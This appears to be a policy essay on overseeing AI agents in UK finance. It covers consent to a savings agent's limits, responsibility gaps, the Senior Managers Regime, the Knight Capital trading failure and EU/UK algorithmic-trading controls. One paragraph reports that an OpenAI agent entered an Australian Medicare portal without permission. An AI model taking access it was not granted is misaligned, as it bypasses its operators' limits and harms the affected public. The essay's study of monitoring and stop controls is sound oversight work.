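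Direct debits also don't rely on consent alone. In the UK, a guarantee scheme entitles customers to advance notice when the amount or date changes, and to a refund from their bank if there is an error. She doesn't need to watch her direct debits closely because a mistake is easy to put right. The savings agent's transfers have an advantage over direct debits because the money still belongs to her afterwards.

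The bank could borrow from this arrangement by letting her choose five destination accounts in advance, with their charges and notice periods listed on one page. This would fix the payees, so she would miss a better rate at a sixth bank, but she would know what she had agreed to. She would still need the agent to check what it costs to leave each account.

### People who never agreed

Suppose a man and a woman have a joint savings account whose terms let either of them give instructions. He accepts the agent's limits without telling her. On Wednesday night, the agent moves £2,000 to a notice account, and on Friday her payment to a builder fails. His consent may have been informed, specific and free, but the transfer also affected her, and she had not consented.

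The bank could solve this by asking both account holders. The gym member whose place another customer's agent cancelled had a similar claim, because only he could consent to giving it up. An agent that takes something from an identifiable person needs that person's agreement or some other authority, such as a law that allows a council to stop a payment.

It is impossible to ask everyone affected for consent when the effects of agents spread through a market. Mills suggests that if enough people used agents, money could move continuously and change the price of savings and insurance. Suppose a bank pays 1% to customers who never switch and 4% to new ones. If agents moved everyone to the best rate, the bank might replace both with a single rate of 2.5%. A customer who had never switched or used an agent would gain, while one who had always found the best rate herself would lose.

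Respondents to the Review worried that more detailed data and personalised pricing would weaken risk pooling in insurance, where lower-risk customers help cover the cost of higher-risk ones. Premiums could then rise for higher-risk customers whether or not they used AI themselves.

Ordinary competition has effects like these too, and a saver who moves her money by hand doesn't ask the bank's other customers first. Individual consent can't address the effects of thousands of agents making the same move on one night, but a cap on total transfers or supervision of the market can help. People who suffer a particular loss also need a way to complain, even though they have no contract with the agent's provider.

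### What it costs to ask again

A bank can strengthen standing consent by asking the customer to renew it, sending her plain summaries, offering a cooling-off period or making consent easy to withdraw. All of these take some of the customer's attention, and she turned on the agent partly to save it. The table compares these measures, assuming she spends one minute on each transfer, question or weekly summary and five minutes on a full review of the limits.

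| Arrangement | Her time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of all 48 transfers | 48 minutes a year | She may stop reading |
| Weekly summary | 52 minutes a year | The transfer has already happened |
| Yearly renewal | 5 minutes a year | A fault can last for months |
| 14-day cooling-off period | 5 minutes, once | Most problems appear later |
| Easy withdrawal | Almost none until she uses it | She has to notice a reason |
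| A question only when a move triggers a charge | About 30 seconds a year | It misses other kinds of harm |

Reading a weekly summary properly would take her longer than approving the transfers did. The summary interrupts her less, and her money earns interest even before she reads it. But if the bank expects her to spend only a few seconds on it, the wording has to make a bad transfer obvious. "Moved £2,000 from 4.0% to 4.1%" is accurate and sounds like good news. "You paid £60 to earn £2 more a year" describes the same transfer and would probably make her call the bank.

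The cooling-off period is weak because it starts too early. The agent makes about two transfers for each customer in 14 days. If 1% of transfers trigger a charge, a customer has about a 2% chance of seeing a charge before the period ends. The bank could instead start a new cooling-off period whenever the agent does something for the first time, such as using a notice account. It would then have to make sure the customer could still reverse that transfer without a loss.

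Renewal would be more useful if the bank showed her the results as well as the terms. In the spring, she had to imagine what the agent would do. A year later, the bank can show her the 48 transfers, the extra interest and every charge, so she knows much more when she agrees again.

The bank would also have to decide what happens if she ignores the renewal. If the agent continues, the bank is treating her silence as consent. If it stops, her savings may sit in an account paying 1%. Mills thinks the greatest benefit of agents is good outcomes that don't depend on constant engagement, but people who rarely engage are also the most likely to miss a renewal. Such a customer with £1,500 would lose about £3.75 a month in interest if the agent stopped, so the bank could send several reminders before the loss became serious. While it waits, it could also stop new transfers to unfamiliar accounts and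 leave existing savings where they are.

Customers may care less about how they give consent than about getting their money back. When Yonder asked what would make people more likely to use AI for their finances, 32% chose clear rules to protect them if something went wrong as one of their top three reasons, while 22% chose an easy way to opt out or speak to a person. Another 24% said nothing on the list would persuade them.

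## Who answers for actions nobody approved one by one

The customer who paid £60 to earn £2 of interest may want her money back, an explanation, or an apology from whoever got it wrong, and she could get one without the others. Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain what happened, be judged on it and bear the consequences. Moral responsibility, as philosophers use the term in this debate, is mostly about whether somebody deserves blame.

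The bank could refund the £60 even if none of its staff did anything wrong, and the FCA could still demand an explanation after the bank had refunded every customer. An engineer who ignored a colleague's warning about withdrawal charges may deserve blame, but the customer would claim against the bank rather than the engineer.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn while they work can cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

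1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. An operating manual normally gives the operator this control, because it specifies how the machine will behave. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
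4. In a growing number of situations, nobody can supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, it knows more than its supervisor, or supervision would cost too much.
5. Therefore, some of the harm these machines do is nobody's responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have predicted this wait.

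The argument doesn't apply to the £60 charge, because step 3 is false in that case. The savings agent's engineers knew that it compares only interest rates, so anyone who had asked them about withdrawal charges could have predicted the loss.

A better example would be an agent that uses a language model to read each account's terms. Suppose it has read thousands of pages correctly, and one night it mistakes a one-month bonus rate for a permanent one. Nobody could have predicted that particular mistake, but the bank's tests might have shown that the agent misreads the terms in one transfer per thousand, or about 40 a month. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they guarantee nothing about a particular case. That objection is reasonable for blame but weak for liability, since a bank that expects 40 bad transfers a month can set money aside to refund them. Matthias mostly treats moral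 and legal responsibility together.

Step 4 also combines different situations. A person can't supervise a machine that acts faster than she can think, but the bank could hire enough people to check every transfer. Somebody at the bank chose not to because it would cost too much, and that person can answer for the choice.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of at least four problems. They also point out that gaps don't require a machine that learns. Large organisations have long had a problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to a bad outcome that it is hard to blame any of them. The £60 charge can therefore fall into a gap even though it was predictable.

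The table shows how their four gaps apply to the bank and to a council whose agent stops housing support. The last column describes what happens when people review the agent's actions afterwards instead of approving them.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Effect of later review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame | Everyone involved in the £60 transfer has a good excuse | Wider for the first bad transfer, narrower for later ones |
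| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The overseer can't tell the customer why the agent chose that account | Wider |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to a forum that can question and judge it | The council can't explain a decision because a contractor wrote the rules | Little direct effect |
| Active responsibility | People who know they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The engineers leave charges to the reviewers, who assume the engineers dealt with them | Wider if everyone expects somebody else to catch the fault |

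Reviewing an AI's actions afterwards, instead of approving each one first, most clearly widens the gap in moral accountability. A customer who approves a transfer has a reason for it, even if it is a bad one. If the AI makes the transfer without that approval, an overseer who reads about it days later can only reconstruct a reason that nobody had at the time.

The overseer's culpability can change over time. Before the first review, she can fairly say that she didn't know about the charges. Once she has seen a charge, she no longer has that excuse for later transfers that she has the power to stop.

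The council's problem has a different source. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it to the way digital systems move discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Even if an official approved each of the agent's decisions, she might not be able to explain the rules behind them.

### Did somebody already decide?

Perhaps the decision that matters was to set the agent's limits and launch it. If so, the bank doesn't need to find anyone who decided on the £60 transfer. Matthias accepts part of this view in two footnotes, saying that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling learning lifts if it didn't warn buyers of the dangers, and that a society may choose to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

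Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, go further and argue that some accidents involving AI can be nobody's fault without this being a moral problem. People already accept that a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible.

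Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable. But they object that Simpson and Müller assume people can already say what counts as reasonable care with AI, which is what is in dispute.

The reply works well for faults that people could have found before launch. If the head of savings launched the agent without asking how it treats charges, customers can trace their losses to that decision. If tests had shown that one transfer in a thousand would cost a customer £60, she could have disclosed this, launched the agent anyway and had the bank refund about £2,400 a month.

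This reply works less well for faults that appear later. Suppose the agent handled charges correctly at launch, but its supplier changed the underlying model in August. The launch decision doesn't explain the August losses. Somebody also decided to accept the supplier's updates without testing them again, and somebody decided how often to check the results. It is still right to look for earlier decisions, but there are usually several, made by different people.

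### The Senior Managers Regime

UK financial regulation requires firms to establish in advance who is accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm divides responsibility for its key areas among senior managers, whose appointments the FCA must approve. Each manager has a formal statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in her area.

Suppose the bank's head of savings is the senior manager responsible for the agent. If the bank breaks a rule, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA penalise her under this duty only if it shows that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing. The bank may owe customers compensation even if she took those steps.

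Mills thinks personal accountability would be especially useful if firms race to adopt AI. A company may treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager who is personally answerable has a reason to resist the rush.

The Mills Review finds that when the human is an observer, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". It remains clear because the statement of responsibilities names the head of savings whether or not anyone approves transfers. It is harder to exercise because she has to explain and correct decisions that neither she nor her staff made. The Review also warns that the regulator may be unable to identify a "de facto responsible party". Both findings can be true because a document can name a manager who has little actual control over the agent. The FCA would then know whom to question, but not who could have prevented the loss.

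Respondents to the Review wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. So did the House of Commons Treasury Committee, in a report that Linklaters, a law firm, dates to 20 January 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good practice and areas for improvement. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that these examples create no new regulatory expectations. The lawyer David Rundle complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

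Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, so few managers have had to answer for an agent that acts alone.

### Reasonable steps for the savings agent

Before launch, the head of savings should decide whether the bank should use an agent for this job at all. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard infers this from past enforcement cases about new IT systems, and thinks the existing regime already requires managers to consider the case for each AI tool carefully.

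She also needs to know how the agent can fail, though it is unclear how detailed that knowledge must be. The law firm HCR Law asks whether a manager can rely on a general understanding of a tool or must know its more complex features. A practical test would be to show her the terms of the two accounts in the £60 case and ask what the agent will do. To answer correctly, she needs to know that the agent ignores charges, but she does not need to understand the model's mathematics.

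Her staff could then run the agent on a few hundred old accounts, including some with charges and notice periods, before it handles real money. She should also decide who can stop it. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI before they set up governance, so they had no clear way to escalate problems when they arose.

Buying the agent from a supplier wouldn't relieve her of any of this. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's troubled IT migration in 2018. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised its supplier. The case didn't involve AI, but a bank that relies on its supplier's word that an agent is ready has a similar problem.

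She can't read every transfer while the agent is running, and no sensible standard would require it, but she can choose which results she sees and what happens when they look wrong. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the regulator wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agentic systems. The bank could apply this by letting the agent run only while certain conditions hold. For example, it could stop the agent whenever customers' withdrawal charges pass £500 in a day. If a fault made every transfer cost £60, the ninth transfer would trigger the stop after about ten minutes. The bank could also suspend the agent when the model changes, until it passes its launch tests again.

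These steps cost little compared with the losses they could prevent, which is a good reason to call them reasonable. Having a second person check every transfer would cost far more, and that person might still miss the charges. The standard should also depend on what a manager could have known at the time. If nobody in the industry had seen this kind of fault, the lack of an alarm for it is weak evidence that she was careless.

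After a fault, stopping the agent quickly matters more than fully diagnosing the cause. Suppose the overseer reports on Monday morning that every transfer is triggering a charge. If the head of savings waits three days for the supplier to find the cause, the agent will make about 4,000 more transfers and cost customers another £240,000. She can stop it at once and investigate afterwards. Her duty covers a continuing breach, so she could be held responsible for the delay even if she couldn't have prevented the original fault.

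She should then have her staff preserve the records, find everyone affected and refund them without waiting for complaints, because many customers won't notice a £60 loss. The bank may also have to tell the FCA. Legal 500 reports that the regulator's existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. If an overseer cancelled a batch of harmful transfers just before the money moved, the bank might still have to report it, even though no customer lost anything.

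### When the overseer takes the blame

Naming the people responsible has its own danger, because the person closest to an accident is often the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator in Elish's account absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention focused heavily on the operators although the design of the automated systems had contributed.

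The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the term "liability sponge" for a similar danger in human oversight of AI, that the overseer is there mainly to bear liability.

The savings agent's overseer could easily end up in this position. Even at a minute each, she has time to check fewer than a quarter of the transfers. Suppose her job requires her to sign a weekly form that reads "transfers reviewed". If a fault comes to light, the form is evidence against her, even though her manager gave her a task nobody could have done.

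The bank could change the form to "400 of 9,300 transfers checked; withdrawal charges not shown". The form would then record what she did, and her manager could see from it what nobody is checking. If the manager reads it every week and does nothing, the blame moves to the manager, who has the budget to fix the problem.

The FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it, according to Mondaq. Separating these roles protects the overseer only if the bank also judges them separately. The bank can fairly blame her for ignoring an alarm or signing off transfers she never opened, but it shouldn't blame her for charges her screen didn't show.

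Excusing everyone who lacked complete control would also be a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that when people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to prevent harm, and victims become less likely to receive compensation. They also cite Danaher's suggestion that a gap in culpability can increase people's desire for a scapegoat. So if a bank fails to work out who could have prevented a fault, the overseer may be more likely to take the blame.

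A senior manager can also become a scapegoat. She has more power than the overseer because she can refuse to launch the agent, but she can't inspect a model that belongs to another company. It is fair to hold her responsible for choosing a supplier that wouldn't tell her about changes to the model, but hardly fair to blame her for a change that the supplier promised not to make, then made and concealed.

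### One error, four companies

When several companies supply and run an agent, it is harder to learn who could have prevented a loss. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the provider of a model, the provider of an agent built on it and the deployer of that agent can be different legal entities, each with its own obligations. If a customer also uses her own agent, the company that provides it is involved too.

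Suppose the bank buys its savings agent from a software supplier, which built it on another company's model. The customer has told the personal agent on her phone to reject any transfer that costs more than it earns. Before each transfer, the bank's agent sends a proposal to her agent, which can object.

The model provider releases an update. The new model misreads the terms of the customer's old account and reports that there is no withdrawal charge. The bank's agent sends a proposal listing the charge as £0, her agent doesn't object, and she loses £60.

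| Company | Its part in the error | What its records show | What it may not know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Released the update | When the model changed and how it did in tests | That any customer lost money |
| Software supplier | Used the new model without retesting the agent | The account terms that went into the model and the summary that came out | Whether the bank completed the transfer |
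| Bank | Made the transfer | The proposal, the transfer and the £60 charge | That the model had changed |
| Provider of the customer's agent | Supplied the agent that didn't object | Her instructions and a proposal with no charge | The old account's real terms |

The clearest evidence is in the supplier's records, which show a £60 charge going into the model and £0 coming out. But the customer has no contract with the supplier and may not know it exists.

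She complains to the bank, which replies that her own agent had the chance to object. Her agent's provider replies that the proposal listed no charge. Both replies are true, and her claim goes no further unless somebody compares the proposal with the terms of her old account.

She shouldn't have to trace the error any further back. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that, under the FCA's November expectations, a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if a third party supplies the system. If the bank rejects her complaint, she can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms and can order a firm to pay.

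The simplest arrangement would be for the bank to refund her and then recover the money from the supplier. Nobody would hire an expert to trace a £60 loss, but a bank with thousands of identical losses has good reason to. It can also demand records under its contract, which she can't. But the bank then pays for other companies' mistakes, and it may not recover much if it depends on a large provider that won't accept liability. Mills expects AI to make firms dependent on suppliers with this kind of market power.

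Her position is worse if her own agent made the mistake. If the proposal correctly listed the £60 charge and her agent let it through despite her instructions, the bank has a stronger defence, because it told her representative about the charge. She can't sue the agent, since AI systems have no legal personality in UK law. The agent's provider may be a technology company that the FCA doesn't regulate, and the ombudsman may then be unable to help. Mills notes that consumer law may sometimes provide redress outside the FCA's remit, but cites a finding by the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, that the effectiveness of consumer law can depend on the context. A court claim over £60 would hardly be worth her time, so her claim is most likely to end here.

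A bank can settle some of this before it accepts instructions from customers' agents. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it is allowed to do and how customers will get support when something goes wrong. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. A bank could, for example, promise to refund any charge that its own proposal misstated, whatever the customer's agent did in reply.

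All of this assumes that the companies tell one another about faults promptly. A recent case in Australia shows how slowly such information can be passed on. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Nobody had given the agent permission to enter the portal, so this was not a case of an agent making a poor choice within agreed limits.

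If the savings agent's model had a fault that triggered a £60 charge on one transfer in a hundred, the bank might not notice for some time. In 12 weeks, about 1,100 customers would pay a total of about £67,000. The bank's contract could require its supplier to report any known fault within a day, but the supplier could do that only if its own contract obliged the model provider to tell it just as quickly.

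## How automated trading has been supervised by limits

Few firms have run an AI agent long enough to learn how its limits fail, but automated share trading has a longer record. For more than twenty years, trading firms have let software send orders to exchanges without anyone approving each one, because the software works far faster than people can read. They rely instead on limits set in advance, staff who watch the results, and a way to stop all automated trading.

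### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

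Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, the firm moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was complete.

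In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function, but it remained on one of the router's eight servers because a technician failed to copy the new code there. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

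From 8.01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders for each customer order, however many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares short.

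Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

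The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

### The checks that could have stopped it

Several missing checks could have prevented the loss or kept it small.

| Missing check | What it could have revealed or done | When |
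| --- | --- | --- |
| A test of Power Peg after the 2005 change | Shown that the function no longer stopped when an order was complete | Seven years earlier |
| A second technician to check the installation | Found the server that still had the old code | In the days before |
| An alert based on the 97 emails | Shown that something was wrong with the router | Up to 89 minutes before the market opened |
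| A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | Shown that the router was trading more than customers had ordered | Almost at once |
| A limit on the whole firm's exposure that blocks further orders | Stopped the trading without anyone diagnosing the fault | As soon as Knight reached the limit |
| A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Stopped the trading while technicians investigated | Soon after staff saw the positions |

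The second technician would have been the cheapest. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the whole event.

Knight had set a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted positions were accumulating, but hadn't connected it to any control that could block orders. If those positions, worth about $6.65 billion, had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed the cap within the first second. An automatic stop at that level might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, since the account had other uses, but even many such interruptions would have cost less than the $460 million Knight lost.

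Another control restricted how far an order's price could be from the market price. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have been a poor defence, because an order could have a normal price and still be one that no customer asked for. The savings agent's £2,000 cap on each transfer has the same weakness.

### The US rule was already in force

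The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure almost two years earlier. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. The broker's systems must be reasonably designed to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for that customer or for the whole firm. They must also be designed to block orders that are obviously wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates.

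The broker must keep these controls under its own authority, so it can't just trust a customer's promise to trade carefully. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports a narrow exception. In the SEC staff's view, a broker may hand over specific regulatory controls by contract, but only to a client that is itself a broker, is better placed to operate them, and isn't trading for its own account.

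At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

Knight's compliance department started an assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011, and the staff involved concluded that the firm complied. But they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so they had no reason to notice that a control was missing.

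The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The chief executive hadn't noticed this drafting mistake, but the SEC still treated it as a violation.

Knight also missed an earlier chance to look for gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether other systems could send mistaken orders. A bank would make the same mistake if it responded to the £60 charge only by adding a rule about withdrawal charges.

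The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule when it announced the penalty. The rule remains in place. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports that the SEC has proposed conforming changes to it as part of a plan to repeal a separate rule about the prices at which shares may trade. These changes would update cross-references without changing the duty to control orders.

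### Europe's more detailed version

The EU's requirements are far more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade using algorithms. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

Under the UK text, a firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its launch. Before launch, the firm sets limits on the algorithm's positions, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on how many financial instruments it can trade and trading venues it can use. For every material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. If Knight had kept such a record for each server, somebody might have noticed that the entry for one server was missing.

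Once the algorithm is running, automatic controls block orders with abnormal prices or sizes. Another control shuts the system down after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. That control comes closest to what Knight's router lacked, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the fault.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that doesn't answer to that trader must both watch the trading live. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in those five seconds, before anyone had read the alert, so live supervision at that speed works only as a backup to automatic blocks.

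Firms also need a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders. It can't cancel completed trades, so using it halfway through Knight's 45 minutes would have left the firm with billions of dollars in unwanted positions. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order.

In exceptional circumstances, RTS 6 lets a firm send a specific order that its controls have blocked, provided the risk team verifies it and a designated person authorises it. A bank could use the same process for a customer who needs to move £10,000, without raising the agent's limit for everyone.

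Each year, the firm assesses itself against the whole standard. The risk team writes a report, internal auditors (if the firm has them) check it, and senior management approves it. The firm also has to test whether its systems can handle twice the highest trading and message volumes of the previous six months.

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but regulators expect firms to apply it to AI. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, the briefing is not binding, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual self-assessment. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* adds that trading still counts as algorithmic when people intervene, as long as software decides at least one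 parameter of the order, apart from routing and post-trade processing. A firm therefore still has these duties when an employee approves each order but an algorithm sets the price.

The UK version of RTS 6 also looks settled for now. National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions for the New UK Transaction* describes an FCA consultation, open until November 2026, on removing a record-keeping item about short selling from it.

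### What the FCA found in ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) shows how ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, apply RTS 6. The FCA read the firms' latest self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to follow up on particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these controls on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. Firms launched algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. When an established algorithm moved to a new market, many firms reviewed it as thoroughly as a new algorithm. Some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor.

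The weaknesses were mostly in how people organised and understood the work. Some firms had out-of-date policies or hadn't defined which changes were material. In some cases, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls on orders. Some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and some firms' self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced technology.

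Firms that bought algorithms from vendors relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendors had developed the algorithms.

The review is encouraging about limits but offers only some evidence that they work. The FCA doesn't report how often the controls blocked a bad order or how many bad orders got through, and much of what it read was firms' descriptions of themselves. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, confirms that it also used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they improved.

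### How far the precedent carries

Trading shows that firms can supervise software without approving each action, even when it acts too fast for anyone to approve. Knight made as many trades in 27 seconds as the savings agent makes transfers in a month. But share orders are unusually easy to supervise. They all have the same few parts, while other agents' work is more varied, and the firm can measure prices and positions immediately.

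| | Share order | Savings transfer | Decision on an insurance claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it contains | A share, a price, a quantity, and whether to buy or sell | A sum and two accounts | A judgement about evidence and policy wording |
| What software can easily check first | Price against the market, size, total exposure | The sum, the running total, and charges if it has the data | Whether the file is complete and the payout is under a cap |
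| Who loses money from a mistake | Often the trading firm | Usually the customer | The customer, if the agent wrongly refuses |
| When the harm appears | Within seconds | The same night for a charge, weeks later for a missed house purchase | Perhaps months later, if the customer complains |
| How to put it right | Trade back at the current price | Return the money and refund any charge | Reopen the claim, though evidence may have disappeared |

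A spending cap doesn't prevent wrongly refused claims, because a refusal costs the insurer nothing. An agent that refused every claim would stay under any payout limit. An alarm on the refusal rate would catch that extreme case, but not an agent that refused the expected number of claims and chose the wrong ones. Errors in letters are even harder to catch, because a letter that wrongly tells a customer she has no right of appeal looks like any other letter. If she believes it, she may miss the deadline to appeal.

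Knight lost its own money, and the losses appeared in its own accounts, so it had every reason to look for the mistake once it knew something was wrong. Customers pay the savings agent's £60 charges, which may appear only in their accounts at another bank. The bank therefore has to collect information about harm that a trading firm gets automatically.

Even in trading, though, some misconduct is hard to measure. An order placed to mislead other investors can have a normal price and size, and staff may only recognise it from a pattern of trades. RTS 6 therefore treats market manipulation differently from disorderly trading. Surveillance software must search the records and produce alerts by the next trading day, and people then investigate them. This is a closer precedent for a claims agent than a price limit is, but it is less reassuring because the FCA found weaknesses in how some firms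 investigated alerts. Some had no formal procedure, which often slowed investigations, and in some cases a few employees had to handle a large number of alerts. Some of the better firms reopened a random sample of closed alerts to check the investigators' work.

General agents often work more slowly than trading software, but this gives people time to step in only if evidence of harm arrives quickly. Suppose an agent decides 500 insurance claims a day and wrongly refuses one in 50. If the first customer's complaint takes 90 days to reach someone who recognises the pattern, the agent will have wrongly refused 900 claims by then. An employee who checked 20 randomly chosen decisions a day would come across a wrong refusal every two or three days on average, though she would have to recognise it from the file.

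A bank could still apply several trading controls to its savings agent with little change. It could launch the agent with 100 customers, have a second person check each update, and make the agent stop after an unusual number of similar transfers until a named employee restarts it. It could also practise disconnecting the agent, and compare the agent's log with the receiving banks' records, as RTS 6 requires trading firms to compare their logs with those of exchanges. These controls would contain a fault like Knight's, where the agent does far too much of something, but would do little about an agent that makes a normal number of transfers for bad reasons.

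## What current rules ask firms to show

Rules for automated trading can set exact limits and alert times because share orders are so alike. Other AI agents do tasks as varied as scoring loan applicants and ending housing support, so the rules that cover them describe oversight more generally. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | Where it applies | What the organisation has to show | Must a person decide each case? |
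| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed capacities | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Overseers can understand, monitor, overrule and stop the system | No, except when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features |
| Rights in individual decisions | Data-protection law in the EU and UK | A person took a real part in each significant decision, or the people affected have safeguards | No, if the law permits the automated decision and the safeguards are in place |
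| Outcomes | FCA rules for UK finance | Customers get good outcomes, and named people manage the risks | No |
| Voluntary guidance | Singapore's framework for AI agents | Nothing by law, though the framework recommends audits of human oversight | Only at checkpoints the firm chooses |

A firm that supervises its agent by checking results can therefore comply with all four rules in principle, but evidence that satisfies one may do little to show compliance with another.

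### What an overseer must be able to do

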